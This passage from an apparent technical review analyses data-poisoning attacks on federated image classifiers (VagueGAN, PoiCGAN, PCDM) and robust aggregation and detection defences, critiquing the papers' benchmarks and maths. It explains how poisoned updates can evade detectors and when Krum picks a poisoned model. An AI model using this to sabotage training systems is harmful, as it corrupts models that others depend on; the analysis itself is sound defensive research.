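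Other features of the design would produce poor images even without $\kappa$. VagueGAN uses fully connected layers, which are not well suited to images, and trains on one client's data. Sun and colleagues also recommend stopping training at about half the epochs needed for convergence. They argue that an undertrained ordinary GAN produces images that are vague but not noisy, and so not harmful enough. Comparing VagueGAN with an ordinary GAN that has the same network, data and number of epochs would test this claim directly, but their benchmark does not include such a GAN.

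### The VagueGAN benchmark

Sun and colleagues compared VagueGAN with label flipping and with adding noise to real images. They simulated 60 clients and averaged the results over ten runs. Each run had 200 rounds, and the server drew ten clients in each round. The table shows the global model's percentage accuracy when the data are IID and 30% of clients are compromised. CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet each contain photographs in 100 classes.

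| Dataset | No attack | Label flipping | Label flipping with PoisonGAN | Heavy noise | VagueGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.73 | 98.11 | 98.04 | 98.11 | 97.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.97 | 85.48 | 85.09 | 85.56 | 84.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.28 | 72.85 | 72.66 | 73.11 | 71.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.71 | 46.68 | 46.93 | 48.58 | 39.38 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 49.25 | 42.01 | 41.40 | 36.17 | 29.35 |

VagueGAN did the most damage on all five datasets, but on the first three it beat label flipping by less than one percentage point. The comparison also favours VagueGAN because it replaces the images of every class, while the label-flipping attacker relabels only class 6 as class 0 (frogs as airplanes on CIFAR-10) and so mostly affects one class in ten. For the two larger datasets, the note "x10" suggests that ten classes out of 100 are flipped. An attacker who wanted to lower overall accuracy by label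 flipping would also relabel every class, and the benchmark does not test that.

PoisonGAN, the attack that uses the global model as a discriminator, only enlarges the dataset here before the labels are flipped. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a further 0.19 points, or 19 of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 0.25 points higher with PoisonGAN than without it. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

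They don't show that extra generated images are useless, though, because the attacker added images equal to only 10% of each client's local data. A CIFAR-10 client holds about 833 images, including about 83 of frogs, so it would gain roughly eight mislabelled frog images if the generator covers all classes evenly. That would raise the share of mislabelled frog images across the federation from 30% to 32%. Eight more real frog images would presumably have had about the same effect. The grapevine attacker, who cannot flip stored labels, would need about 14 times as many generated images per original as this attacker added to mislabel 30% of one class.

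VagueGAN's much larger effect on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet has several possible causes. These datasets are harder, and every attack in the benchmark did more damage on them. Each CIFAR-100 client also has only about eight images per class, which is very little for any GAN. The benchmark used 600 training epochs for every dataset, although Sun and colleagues estimate that VagueGAN converges after 600 epochs on MNIST, 1,600 on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on Mini-ImageNet. By those estimates, the generator had finished training on MNIST, where accuracy fell by 1.3 points, but was less than a third of the way through on Mini-ImageNet, where accuracy fell by 19.9 points.

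On Fashion-MNIST, the generated images must have caused almost all of the 3.2-point loss in accuracy. Losing the real data of the 30% of clients that were compromised hardly mattered. When Sun and colleagues used their detection method, Model Consistency-Based Defense, to exclude nearly all of those clients, accuracy recovered to 87.89%, within 0.1 points of the result without an attack. Missing data could matter more on CIFAR-100, where each class has far fewer training images.

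### PoiCGAN: one class under another's label

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PoiCGAN*, designed a targeted attack on classifiers for industrial images, such as photographs of steel defects. They too start from a conditional GAN, but they change the pairs of images and labels that the discriminator learns to accept. In each training step, it receives:

- real images of the source class with the target label, to accept as real;
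- real images of the other classes with their correct labels, also to accept as real;
- generated images with the target label, to reject.

In the paper's notation, where $x_s$ is an image of the source class, $t$ the target label, and $x_i$ an image of another class with its own label $y_i$, the discriminator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}[\log D(x_i|y_i)] - \mathbb{E}[\log D(x_s|t)] - \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z|t)|t))]$$

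PoiCGAN's generator always receives the target label and learns to produce images that resemble the source class. Liu and colleagues call this "automatic label flipping". In practice it amounts to flipping the labels first and then training a conditional GAN on the relabeled images. The grapevine attacker produces the same kind of poisoned data with an ordinary GAN. PoiCGAN's discriminator also receives images from the other classes, which might help when source images are scarce, but Liu and colleagues do not compare the two methods.

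Besides the mismatched pairs, the generator may also learn from correctly labeled ones, because real images of the target class carry the target label too and the description does not exclude them. With six equally common classes and equal batches of source and non-source images, about one in six real images with the target label would show the target class. A generator that imitated this mixture perfectly would label a sixth of its images correctly, and those images would not work as poison.

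The printed generator loss has the wrong sign:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z|t)|t))]$$

Liu and colleagues minimise this by gradient descent and write that the generator should bring $D$ close to 1. But the loss is 2.30 when $D$ is 0.9 and 0.11 when $D$ is 0.1, so minimising it would train the generator to produce images that the discriminator rejects. Removing the minus sign would fix the formula. So would using $-\log D(G(z|t)|t)$, which the paper gives correctly in its introduction to conditional GANs. The pseudocode repeats the error, but the actual code probably uses a working loss, since the published samples look more like the source class as training continues.

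Liu and colleagues simulated 20 clients, eight of them compromised, with the server selecting ten clients per round. The attack ran from round 50 to round 200. The three datasets covered power-line faults, steel defects and surface textures. On average, the global model classified 83.97% of source images as the target class, 15.6 to 30.8 percentage points more than under three earlier attacks, including Tolpegin and colleagues' label flipping. The abstract misstates this as a success rate "83.97% higher than baseline methods". Overall accuracy fell by an average of 8.9 points to 85.1%, while the earlier attacks reduced it by an average of more than 20 points.

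Liu and colleagues also tested one defence on each dataset, with the following success rates:

| Dataset | Defence | Label flipping | PoiCGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-line faults | FLAME | 8.7% | 56.5% |
| Steel defects | RLR | 25.0% | 70.0% |
| Surface textures | Krum | 15.0% | 75.0% |

FLAME clusters the updates, limits their size and adds noise, while RLR adjusts the server's learning rate based on how much clients agree. Each defence was tested on a different dataset, so the results cannot be used to tell which one works best. The test sets are also small. The power-line rates exactly match 2 and 13 images out of 23, and one fault group in that dataset has 23 test images. A gap that wide is unlikely to come from the choice of test images, but another training run might give a noticeably different result.

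In the poisoned rounds, the compromised clients train only on generated images, all with the target label. Anyone who could count a client's labels would notice this immediately. Training on a single class may also explain part of the success rate, because it pushes the model towards the target label for all images. A fairer comparison with label flipping would give both attackers the same number of mislabelled images and the same remaining data, but the paper does not show that it did this.

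Liu and colleagues varied how long the generator trained on the texture dataset. With longer training, the attack's success rate rose and then fell, and they settled on 200 iterations, where it was 80%. They suggest that better images turn the attack into ordinary label flipping, which conflicts more strongly with what the model learns from clean clients. If so, an attacker gains nothing from perfect realism. But the texture test set appears to have about 20 images per class, so each image changes the success rate by about five percentage points, and the decline may be partly noise.

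### PCDM and its poisoning vector

VagueGAN's designers found that a compromised client's updates vary less from round to round than a clean client's. They attribute this weakness to GAN-generated images being similar to one another. In *PCDM*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), members of the same group, therefore replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which they expected to produce more varied images.

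A diffusion model's network learns to estimate the random noise in an image, so that it can remove the noise step by step. PCDM adds a "poisoning vector" $v$ at every step:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t + r(v) - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta\big(x_t + r(v),\, t\big)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly denoised image with $t$ steps left, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise in it. The number $\alpha_t$ is 1 minus the variance of the noise added at step $t$, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these numbers up to that step, and $\sigma_t z$ is a small amount of fresh noise. The function $r$ reshapes $v$ to fit the image. Setting $v$ to zero gives an ordinary diffusion model.

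The vector is random, with mean $\mu_v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$. The mean shifts all the images in one direction, and the standard deviation controls how much they vary. Sun and colleagues recommend a mean of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 1. Diffusion models usually work with pixel values between −1 and 1, so the code presumably scales the vector down before adding it. The vector does not depend on the classifier under attack, although the paper calls one related term an "adversarial gradient". PCDM therefore adds controlled noise during generation and, unlike the data-free attacks of Huang and colleagues, does not search for images that mislead a particular model.

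Diffusion models are slow, so PCDM uses 20 large steps instead of the standard model's 1,000 or so small ones. On an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, training PCDM and generating 3,000 CIFAR-10 images took 211 seconds, compared with 1,445 for a standard diffusion model and 189 for VagueGAN. The large steps also leave some noise in the images, which suits the attacker.

Sun and colleagues tested the design without the vector and also tested a standard diffusion model as a control. The standard model's images had little effect except on CIFAR-100, which they attribute to the small amount of data per client. These results suggest that replacing real images with reasonably good generated ones does little harm on simple datasets, and that PCDM's added noise and coarse steps cause most of the damage there. The VagueGAN benchmark lacks this kind of control.

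### How PCDM compares with VagueGAN

With IID data and 30% of clients compromised, PCDM lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 71.7%, compared with 71.9% for VagueGAN. On CIFAR-100, PCDM lowered it to 37.3% and VagueGAN to 39.4%. Sun and colleagues' table compares the two attacks over four datasets, two ways of distributing the data and four shares of compromised clients. PCDM did more damage in 25 of the 32 comparisons, VagueGAN did more in five, and two were ties, although the paper describes PCDM as consistently more effective. On non-IID CIFAR-100 with 30% of clients compromised, VagueGAN lowered accuracy by 2.1 points more than PCDM.

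Even these comparisons are doubtful. The PCDM paper reports results for 100 clients, with 20 drawn per round, and states that all attacks used the same data split and random seeds. Yet after rounding to one decimal place, all its figures for label flipping, PoisonGAN, noise and VagueGAN match those of the earlier benchmark, which drew 10 of 60 clients per round. Separate experiments would almost certainly differ somewhere, so either the description of the set-up is wrong or the older results were reused. If they were reused, the small differences between PCDM and VagueGAN could come from the set-up rather than the generator.

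### Eleven defences on five datasets

Sun and colleagues tested PCDM on five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and VRAI, a collection of vehicle photographs. They used only Fashion-MNIST to test it against eight methods that detect suspicious clients, and used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and VRAI to test it against three robust aggregation rules.

The detectors look for updates that lie far from the others, point in an unusual direction or form a separate cluster. Sun and colleagues report that they generally caught label flipping, did moderately well against noise and struggled with generated images. Model Consistency-Based Defense did better than the others against noise and VagueGAN but also failed to detect PCDM. To rank the detectors, they combined two measures into one score:

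$$100 \times \big(0.6 \times \text{recall} + 0.4 \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})\big)$$

Recall is the share of poisoned models that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. A detector that flags no models scores 40 and one that flags every model scores 60, so a score from 40 to 60 may mean the detector is no better than guessing.

PCDM is also easy to hide on Fashion-MNIST, where it lowered accuracy by only 3.8 points with 30% of clients compromised, compared with 18.4 points on CIFAR-100. Testing the detectors on CIFAR-100 would show whether they still miss the attack when it does serious damage.

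The aggregation tests used ResNet-18, a larger network, and gave clearer figures. SignGuard filters updates by direction and size, while LASA filters them layer by layer. Multi-Krum is the rule that Huang and colleagues call mKrum.

| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy with 30% compromised | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 90.25 | 84.73 | 5.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 83.51 | 82.79 | 0.72 |
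| CIFAR-10 | SignGuard | 89.90 | 85.32 | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | LASA | 91.95 | 85.84 | 6.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | FedAvg | 65.99 | 55.26 | 10.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | Multi-Krum | 52.66 | 50.68 | 1.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | SignGuard | 63.64 | 56.83 | 6.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | LASA | 63.96 | 61.15 | 2.81 |

Sun and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that PCDM is a substantial threat to every defence they tested. Multi-Krum lost very little accuracy to the attack, although it was so much less accurate without an attack that plain averaging (FedAvg) still did better under attack. On CIFAR-100, LASA prevented about three quarters of the accuracy loss and lowered accuracy by only two points when there was no attack. On CIFAR-10, however, it lost slightly more accuracy to the attack than FedAvg did. The results vary too much between the two datasets to support a general claim that PCDM does or does not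 threaten these defences.

### Damage and detectability

All three attacks aim for updates that do damage without standing out. To measure how well an attack hides, the papers use principal component analysis (PCA), which here summarises each client's thousands of parameters in two numbers that preserve as much of the variation between clients as possible. The VagueGAN and PoiCGAN papers then take the centre of the clean models, $u$, and the centre of the poisoned ones, $u^p$, and define stealth as

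$$S = \frac{1}{\lVert u - u^p \rVert}$$

For VagueGAN, more training epochs made the attack stealthier but less damaging, while a larger $\kappa$ did the opposite. PCDM behaved similarly. More epochs or diffusion steps made its images closer to real ones and the attack weaker, while a stronger poisoning vector made the attack more damaging but easier to detect.

The scores are not comparable between papers because distances depend on the network, its training and how the parameters are scaled before PCA. Sun and colleagues consider VagueGAN detectable when $S$ falls below 0.05 (a distance above 20), while the PCDM paper puts the limit at a distance of about 15. PoiCGAN scored 375 on the power-line images, compared with 58 to 67 for the earlier attacks, so its centres were 0.003 apart. Reducing each model to two numbers can also hide a difference that another summary would reveal.

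On Fashion-MNIST, with six of 20 clients compromised, a PCA-based detector found an average of 5.3 of the six when they flipped labels, 5.1 when they added heavy noise, and only 0.9 when they used VagueGAN. VagueGAN also did slightly more damage than either of the other attacks. This is the best evidence that a purpose-built generator can make poisoning harder to detect without making it less damaging, at least against detectors that were not designed for it.

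An update can be harmful without being unusual because the server averages many updates. Suppose clean updates have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and each compromised client shifts its update by 0.5 in that direction, which is too little to make any single update look strange. If 30% of clients are compromised, the average shifts by 0.15. In a round of 20 clients, random differences move the average by about 0.22, so even the average looks normal. Over many rounds, the random differences largely cancel, leaving the shift.

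### Data needed, originals and size of effect

The table compares the three attacks. The number of images per client assumes an even split.

| | VagueGAN | PoiCGAN | PCDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Lower overall accuracy | Misclassify one class | Lower overall accuracy |
| Labels | Correct | Wrong for the source class | Correct |
| Images per client | About 833 (CIFAR-10) | About 63 to 196, depending on the dataset | 500 (CIFAR-10) |
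| Originals kept | No | No | No |
| Compromised clients | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Effect | Accuracy down 4.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.3 on CIFAR-100 | 84% of the source class misclassified, accuracy down 8.9 points | Accuracy down 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 18.4 on CIFAR-100 |

PoiCGAN has the least data. If the steel images are evenly split, each client has about ten images of the source class and the eight compromised clients have 84 in total, about a quarter of what the grapevine attacker has for leaf blight. VagueGAN and PCDM need no images from other clients. VagueGAN also has a version that learns without labels, which Sun and colleagues found about as damaging as the version with labels but slower to train.

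None of the papers tests its generator under the grapevine rule, where the original images stay in place. PoiCGAN would probably lose the least effectiveness, because its images would work like the mislabelled leaves. Adding noisy images with correct labels is a much weaker attack, because the client would still learn each class from its real photographs. A moderate amount of noise might even make the model more robust, as ordinary augmentation often does. An attacker who can only add images therefore has little reason to prefer VagueGAN or PCDM to an ordinary generator with wrong labels.

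## Median, trimmed mean and Krum against generated poison

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that, under plain averaging, a single client that knows the other updates can set the global model to any value. Robust aggregation rules limit how far outliers can pull the result. Psychogyios and colleagues tested their attacks against three such rules, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, and found that none helped much.

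### The three rules

The median and the trimmed mean, which Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, handle each parameter separately. Suppose $n$ clients return the values $w_j^1, \dots, w_j^n$ for parameter $j$. The median rule sorts them and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if $n$ is even:

$$w_j = \operatorname{median}(w_j^1, \dots, w_j^n)$$

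The trimmed mean drops the $b$ lowest and $b$ highest values and averages the rest. With $w_j^{(i)}$ for the $i$-th value in sorted order,

$$w_j = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} w_j^{(i)}$$

The number $b$ should be at least the number of compromised clients, so the server has to know or guess how many there are.

Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole models. It gives each client $i$ a score

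$$s(i) = \sum_{l \in N_i} \lVert w^i - w^l \rVert^2$$

where $w^i$ is the client's full list of parameters, $N_i$ is the set of the $n-f-2$ other clients whose updates lie nearest to it, and $f$ is the number of compromised clients the server expects. The update with the lowest score becomes the next global model, and the server discards all the others. Krum requires $2f+2<n$, which three compromised clients out of ten just satisfy.

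Bulyan combines the two approaches by using Krum to select a set of clients and then, for each parameter, averaging the values closest to that set's median. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *SoK*, a benchmark of 17 defences, Bulyan needs $n \geq 4f+3$, so three compromised clients require at least 15 clients in total. Because $f$ must be less than a quarter of $n$, Bulyan's guarantee cannot cover an attacker with 30% of the clients, whatever the size of the federation. Psychogyios and colleagues describe Bulyan but did not test it.

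### Ten clients, three of them compromised

Suppose seven honest clients return 0.41, 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 0.51, 0.55 and 0.60 for one parameter, with a mean of 0.50, and three other clients are compromised. In the first case, the compromised clients all return 5. In the second, they return 0.57, 0.58 and 0.59, which are within the range of the honest values.

| Rule | Poisoned values of 5 | Poisoned values of 0.57 to 0.59 |
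|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1.85 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Trimmed mean, $b=3$ | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Krum, $f=3$ | 0.48 | 0.57 |

With extreme values, all three rules stay close to 0.50. The trimmed mean removes every poisoned value, and Krum gives the compromised clients scores of about 59, compared with 0.012 for the honest client it selects.

With moderate values, the plain mean comes closest to 0.50. The median is 0.53 in both cases, because it depends on how many values lie above it, not on how far above they are. The trimmed mean drops four honest values and only two poisoned ones. Krum selects a compromised client, because the three poisoned values and the two highest honest ones form the tightest group.

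Krum's choice can depend on small details, such as the number of neighbours in the score. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses a version with one more neighbour than the original, and in the second case that version would select the honest client at 0.55. The paper defines the neighbourhood as the $n-f$ nearest updates. Psychogyios and colleagues give the same number, so they may have used this version instead of the original.

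### How clean images keep an update close

The grapevine attacker cannot choose a value such as 0.58 directly, but mixing clean and generated images tends to produce one. If a compromised client adds one generated image for each leaf blight original, generated images make up about 19% of its training set. Suppose training on the clean images alone would give 0.50 for some parameter and training on the generated images alone would give 0.90. As long as local training is short, the mixture gives roughly

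$$0.81 \times 0.50 + 0.19 \times 0.90 \approx 0.58$$

An attacker who discarded the originals would return 0.90, well outside the honest range.

Some parameters probably fall outside that range, especially those connected to the "healthy" and "leaf blight" outputs, where Tolpegin and colleagues could separate the updates of ordinary label flippers. But the median and the trimmed mean handle each parameter separately, so outlying values in a few parameters do not help either rule filter out poison in the rest of the network.

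The median also removes very little of a moderate shift. Suppose many clients take part, the honest clients' values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the compromised 30% send values with the same spread around a shifted centre.

| Shift of the compromised clients | Shift of the plain mean | Shift of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.57 |

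Small errors of this kind can add up across the model's parameters. Without strong assumptions about how updates are distributed, the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of parameters, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022).

### When Krum selects a poisoned model

Krum fails differently, because one client supplies every parameter. Let $h$ be the typical squared distance between two honest updates, $c$ the distance between two compromised ones, and $x$ the distance between an honest update and a compromised one, with $x$ larger than $h$. With ten clients, each score covers the five nearest others. An honest client has six honest neighbours, so its score is about $5h$. A compromised client has only two compromised neighbours and needs three honest ones as well,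 so its score is about $2c+3x$. Krum therefore favours a compromised client when

$$2c + 3x < 5h$$

If $h$ is 10 and $x$ is 11, this happens when $c$ is below 8.5. The grapevine attacker might meet this condition by giving all the compromised clients the same generated images, which would make their updates more alike. Even when the condition isn't met, random variation will sometimes give a compromised client the lowest score.

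A poisoned model that Krum selects also reaches the other clients without being averaged with honest clients' models. If the compromised clients add one generated image per original, 50% of the leaf blight images on a compromised client are labelled "healthy", compared with 23% across the federation.

Krum can select a malicious update without violating its guarantee. Blanchard and colleagues prove only that such an update cannot lie too far from the honest ones. They also assume that honest updates are IID and vary little compared with the length of the true gradient, which gives the direction and size of the ideal step. For ten clients with three compromised, their formula requires that length to be more than nine times the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient. The condition becomes harder to meet as the model converges, because the true gradient shrinks while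 the random variation between clients remains.

### The grapevine results

Against the model degradation attack, the median and the trimmed mean each raised accuracy by about 5 points, and Krum raised it by about 7. Against the targeted attack, all three lowered the share of leaf blight images classified as healthy from 58% to about 51%. If a fifth of the images were in the test set, a 7-point improvement would mean about 15 more leaves classified correctly.

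The results do not establish that Krum was the best of the three. With about 930 test images, chance alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.6 points.

The share of the degradation attack's damage that the rules undid depends on which of the paper's figures is correct. They recovered between 17% and 28% of the loss if the attack lowered accuracy by 25 to 30 points, or 42% to 58% if it lowered accuracy by 12 points, as the accuracies in the repair experiment imply. Psychogyios and colleagues put the remaining gap at "5 to 20%", but a 5-point gap is consistent only with the smaller loss and a 20-point gap only with the larger one.

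The median and the trimmed mean did much better in Yin and colleagues' own experiments. When one of ten machines replaced every digit label $y$ in its MNIST data with $9-y$, the accuracy of a convolutional network fell from 94.3% to 77.3% under plain averaging. It was 87.4% with the median and 90.7% with the trimmed mean. In another test, one of ten machines used random labels, as the grapevine degradation attack does. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 83.7%, but was 89.0% with the median. These attackers controlled only 10% of the machines and kept no correctly labelled data, so their updates probably stood out more.

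### Whether the rules failed to find the compromised clients

Psychogyios and colleagues conclude that the three rules "fail to identify the malicious nodes". That wording is misleading for the median and the trimmed mean, because neither rule is designed to identify malicious clients. A compromised client's values can be used for some parameters and discarded for others, and the server never classifies the client as honest or malicious.

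The conclusion is probably right for Krum. If Krum had selected an honest client in every round, the poisoned training would not have affected the global model, and the misclassification rate should have stayed near 2.5%, the rate without an attack. The rate was 51%, so Krum selected compromised clients in at least some rounds. It probably did so near the end of training, since models tend to recover quickly once poisoning stops. A log of the client selected in each round would show whether this is correct.

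The test conditions also favoured the aggregation rules. The data were roughly IID, and the trimmed mean was given the true number of compromised clients, which a real server would not know.

Psychogyios and colleagues' explanation is weaker than their result. They suggest that the rules filtered out a small set of poisoned parameters, such as the biases of the last layer, but let the rest into the global model. This could be true of the median and the trimmed mean, but not of Krum, which, as they acknowledge elsewhere, accepts or rejects a model as a whole. They also argue that training on clean images keeps poisoned parameters close to honest ones, but they did not measure distances between updates. Comparing the distances between honest clients' updates with those between honest and compromised clients' updates would test this directly.

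### The missing runs without an attack

Psychogyios and colleagues compare each defended model under attack with an undefended model under no attack. The difference combines the damage from the attack with any accuracy lost because of the rule itself. Krum, for instance, can lose accuracy because it uses only one client's update in each round. Separating the two effects would require running each rule without an attack, which neither they nor Yin and colleagues did.

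*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) tests median, trimmed mean and Krum. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, without an attack and under label flipping. The last row is the paper's own method.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, flipped | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, flipped | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, flipped |
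|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 67.31 | 31.78 | 89.23 | 38.16 | 98.43 | 36.71 |
| Median | 66.37 | 33.22 | 89.05 | 35.77 | 98.44 | 41.25 |
| Trimmed mean | 66.35 | 33.23 | 89.23 | 37.16 | 98.44 | 34.71 |
| Krum | 60.31 | 60.18 | 86.20 | 43.15 | 97.57 | 48.69 |
| Multi-Krum | 66.64 | 65.06 | 89.14 | 43.11 | 98.48 | 49.82 |
| Loss-based clustering | 67.03 | 64.90 | 88.90 | 88.67 | 98.53 | 98.41 |

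Without an attack, the median and the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by less than one point on every dataset, while Krum lowered it by 7 points on CIFAR-10. If the reductions were similar on the grapevine data, the missing runs would barely affect the conclusions about the median and the trimmed mean, but they could change the conclusion about Krum. Suppose the grapevine model scores 77% without an attack, 50% under attack, and 57% under attack with Krum. If Krum alone lowers accuracy to 70%, the attack reduces accuracy by 13 points with Krum and 27 without it. Krum would then have roughly halved the damage from the attack, even though the final model would still be poor.

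The missing runs matter less for the targeted attack, because an aggregation rule might lower a model's overall accuracy but is unlikely to make it classify half of all leaf blight images as healthy.

### Why non-IID data make the rules weaker

All three rules assume that honest updates resemble each other. If one vineyard has mostly black rot and another mostly healthy vines, their honest updates pull the model in different directions. The seven honest values in the example might then run from 0.1 to 0.9 instead of from 0.41 to 0.60, and a poisoned value of 0.8 would look ordinary. The rules may also discard useful information. If only one vineyard has leaf blight, its update is an outlier, and Krum would probably never select it. Of the 17 defences that Zhang and colleagues list, ten assume IID data.

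Plain averaging can even be the better choice. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. Their analysis uses two distances, both measured from the average gradient of the honest clients:

- $\xi$ is the largest distance to any honest client's gradient, which grows as the data become less alike.
- $A$ is the largest distance to any compromised client's gradient. False labels can only distort a gradient so much, so $A$ is limited, unlike in model poisoning.

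If a share $\delta$ of the clients is compromised, the error remaining after long training is of order $\delta^2 A^2$ for the plain mean and $\delta^2 \xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ for the trimmed mean. When the clients hold very different data, $A$ and $\xi$ are about equal, so at $\delta = 0.3$ the trimmed mean's error is about six times the plain mean's, ignoring constant factors. With IID data, $\xi$ is small and the trimmed mean has the smaller error.

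Peng and colleagues tested this with ten clients, one of which mislabelled its data. When each client held a single class of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, every rule lost accuracy. The plain mean lost the least, and the trimmed mean failed. With moderately skewed data, some robust rules matched or beat the mean. The grapevine data are far less skewed than the extreme case of one class per client.

With IID data and neural networks, they found that plain averaging came close to the accuracy of a model trained without an attack. This is hard to reconcile with the 17-point drop in accuracy that Yin and colleagues measured for the same relabelling on one of ten machines. Yin and colleagues may have stopped training early, since their network reached only 94.3% on MNIST without an attack, while the small network that McMahan and colleagues trained reached 99%.

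### Newer rules against label flipping

In the 2025 comparison of defences above, loss-based clustering lost at most about two points to label flipping. The median and the trimmed mean did little better than plain averaging, and sometimes did worse. Krum and Multi-Krum worked well on CIFAR-10 but lost about half their accuracy on the two easier datasets. The attack cut plain averaging to 37% even on MNIST, so it was probably much stronger than the grapevine attack, and the older rules may have faced more compromised clients than they can handle.

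LFighter, a defence designed for label flipping, clusters only the gradients for the source and target outputs and discards the smaller, denser cluster as probably poisoned. This should work better against the targeted grapevine attack than comparing whole models, because a mislabelled leaf affects those outputs most directly. Peng and colleagues found that LFighter was among the best rules on IID and moderately skewed data but did worse than the plain mean when each client held one class.

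Results from 2026 are also mixed. LASA helped against PCDM on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10, and Krum worked far better against ordinary label flipping than against PoiCGAN.

*AntiFLipper* (2025) instead relies on the accuracy that clients report, which should differ between honest and poisoned data. The server does not need to know how many clients are compromised. The method assumes that nobody tampers with the reports, which fits the grapevine attacker, who cannot change the client's software.

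However, the difference in accuracy would shrink as the attack succeeded. Suppose each compromised client adds one generated image per leaf blight original, and the global model treats generated leaves like real ones and classifies 85% of the other three classes correctly. While the model still recognises leaf blight, a compromised client's reported accuracy is about 16 points below an honest client's. Once the model classifies 58% of leaf blight as healthy, many of its predictions match the false labels, and the difference falls to about 3 points.

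## Detecting poisoned clients and repairing the model

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum compare clients' updates within a single round, and they mostly failed to stop the grapevine attack. Other defences give the server extra data, such as clean images or a record of each client's earlier updates. Psychogyios and colleagues propose a defence that repairs the finished model without looking for compromised clients.

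### Retraining on clean images

For this repair, the server needs a small set of correctly labelled images of all four classes. After the federated training, it trains the global model on them for five more rounds. Psychogyios and colleagues describe the set as "half the size of the clients' datasets", which probably means half the size of one client's. That is about 232 images (54 of leaf blight) with ten clients, and 23 images (five of leaf blight) with 100. If they meant half of all the clients' images combined, the set would hold about 2,300.

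"Data Poisoning of Federated Learning with GAN-Generated Images" tested the repair only with plain averaging. After the targeted attack, the retrained model no longer misclassified leaf blight as healthy, and its results for the other classes stayed the same. After the degradation attack, retraining raised accuracy from 50% to 62%, while the aggregation rules raised it by 5 to 7 points.

A short repair could well be enough for the targeted attack. The poisoned network can probably still detect the lesions, so retraining mainly has to correct their label. Tolpegin and colleagues also saw models recover quickly once label flipping stopped. But in the grapevine experiment, the poisoned updates stop when the clean training starts, so either change could explain the recovery. Five extra rounds with only the honest clients would show how much the clean images contribute.

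It is unclear how fully the model recovered from the degradation attack. Psychogyios and colleagues write that it regained the accuracy of a model trained without an attack. But if the attack lowered accuracy by 25 to 30 points, as they report elsewhere, the repaired model was still 13 to 18 points short.

The experiment also lacks a control in which a new network is trained only on the clean set. If that network reached 62%, federated training would have contributed nothing to the repaired model's accuracy. A second control would give the unattacked model the same five rounds. Any gain there would come from extra training, not from undoing the attack.

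The main weakness of this defence is that someone has to collect and label the clean images, and federated learning exists largely because central collection is difficult. This may be feasible for grapevine leaves, since an agronomist could label a few hundred photographs, but it is much harder for hospital records. The images also have to cover every disease an attacker might target, and a model retrained on leaves from one vineyard may get worse at classifying leaves from the others.

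The repair is also temporary if training continues, because the compromised clients are still in the federation and their next updates start to poison the model again. A server that keeps updating its model would have to retrain after every round, or at least before each release.

### Using clean data during training

FLTrust, an older defence that Cao, Fang and colleagues proposed in 2020, works during training. It scores each client's update against a clean reference dataset, as Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025) explain in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*. The server can therefore limit poisoned updates before they reach the global model.

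Psychogyios and colleagues assume their server has clean data, so they could have tested FLTrust against the grapevine attack, but they do not report doing so. That comparison would show whether the images are more useful for screening updates or for repairing the model at the end.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022) had the server train a GAN on auxiliary data and use its output to validate updates. Several of these researchers had also worked on the 2019 attack that used the global model as a discriminator. Their defence still needs outside data, a requirement that Zafar and colleagues consider impractical in many federations.

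### Model Consistency-Based Defense

Model Consistency-Based Defense (MCD) looks at how each client's models change over many rounds. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024) developed it alongside VagueGAN in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, the latest version of which appeared in a journal in February 2026. The server needs storage for the models and at least one fully trusted client. The server can act as the trusted client by training a local model, but then it also needs clean data.

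MCD works as follows:

1. For 80 rounds, the server collects every model that each client uploads and reduces it to two numbers with PCA.
2. For each client, it calculates the centre of these points (the centroid) and their average distance from it (the footprint).
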